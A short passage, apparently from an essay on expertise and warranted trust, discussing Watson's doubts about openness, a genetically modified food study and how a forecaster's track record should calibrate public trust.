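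Watson also doubts that openness reliably produces trust. In one study, British consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food, but their confidence fell sharply after they heard that the government was satisfied it was safe. People without expertise can imitate the signs of trustworthiness. For example, a forecaster may admit uncertainty in every interview but still forecast poorly, with a Brier score of 0.30.

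A definition of expertise based on *warranted* trust is consistent with Watson's correct point that trust can't make a forecaster accurate. The definition also leaves open how much trust an expert must warrant. A's record warrants preferring A's favoured answer to a typical layperson's, but not believing A's probability of 90%. A newspaper could tell its readers this by reporting that A's favoured answers have been right 64% of the time. This might lower readers' trust in A, but would bring it closer to what A's record supports.
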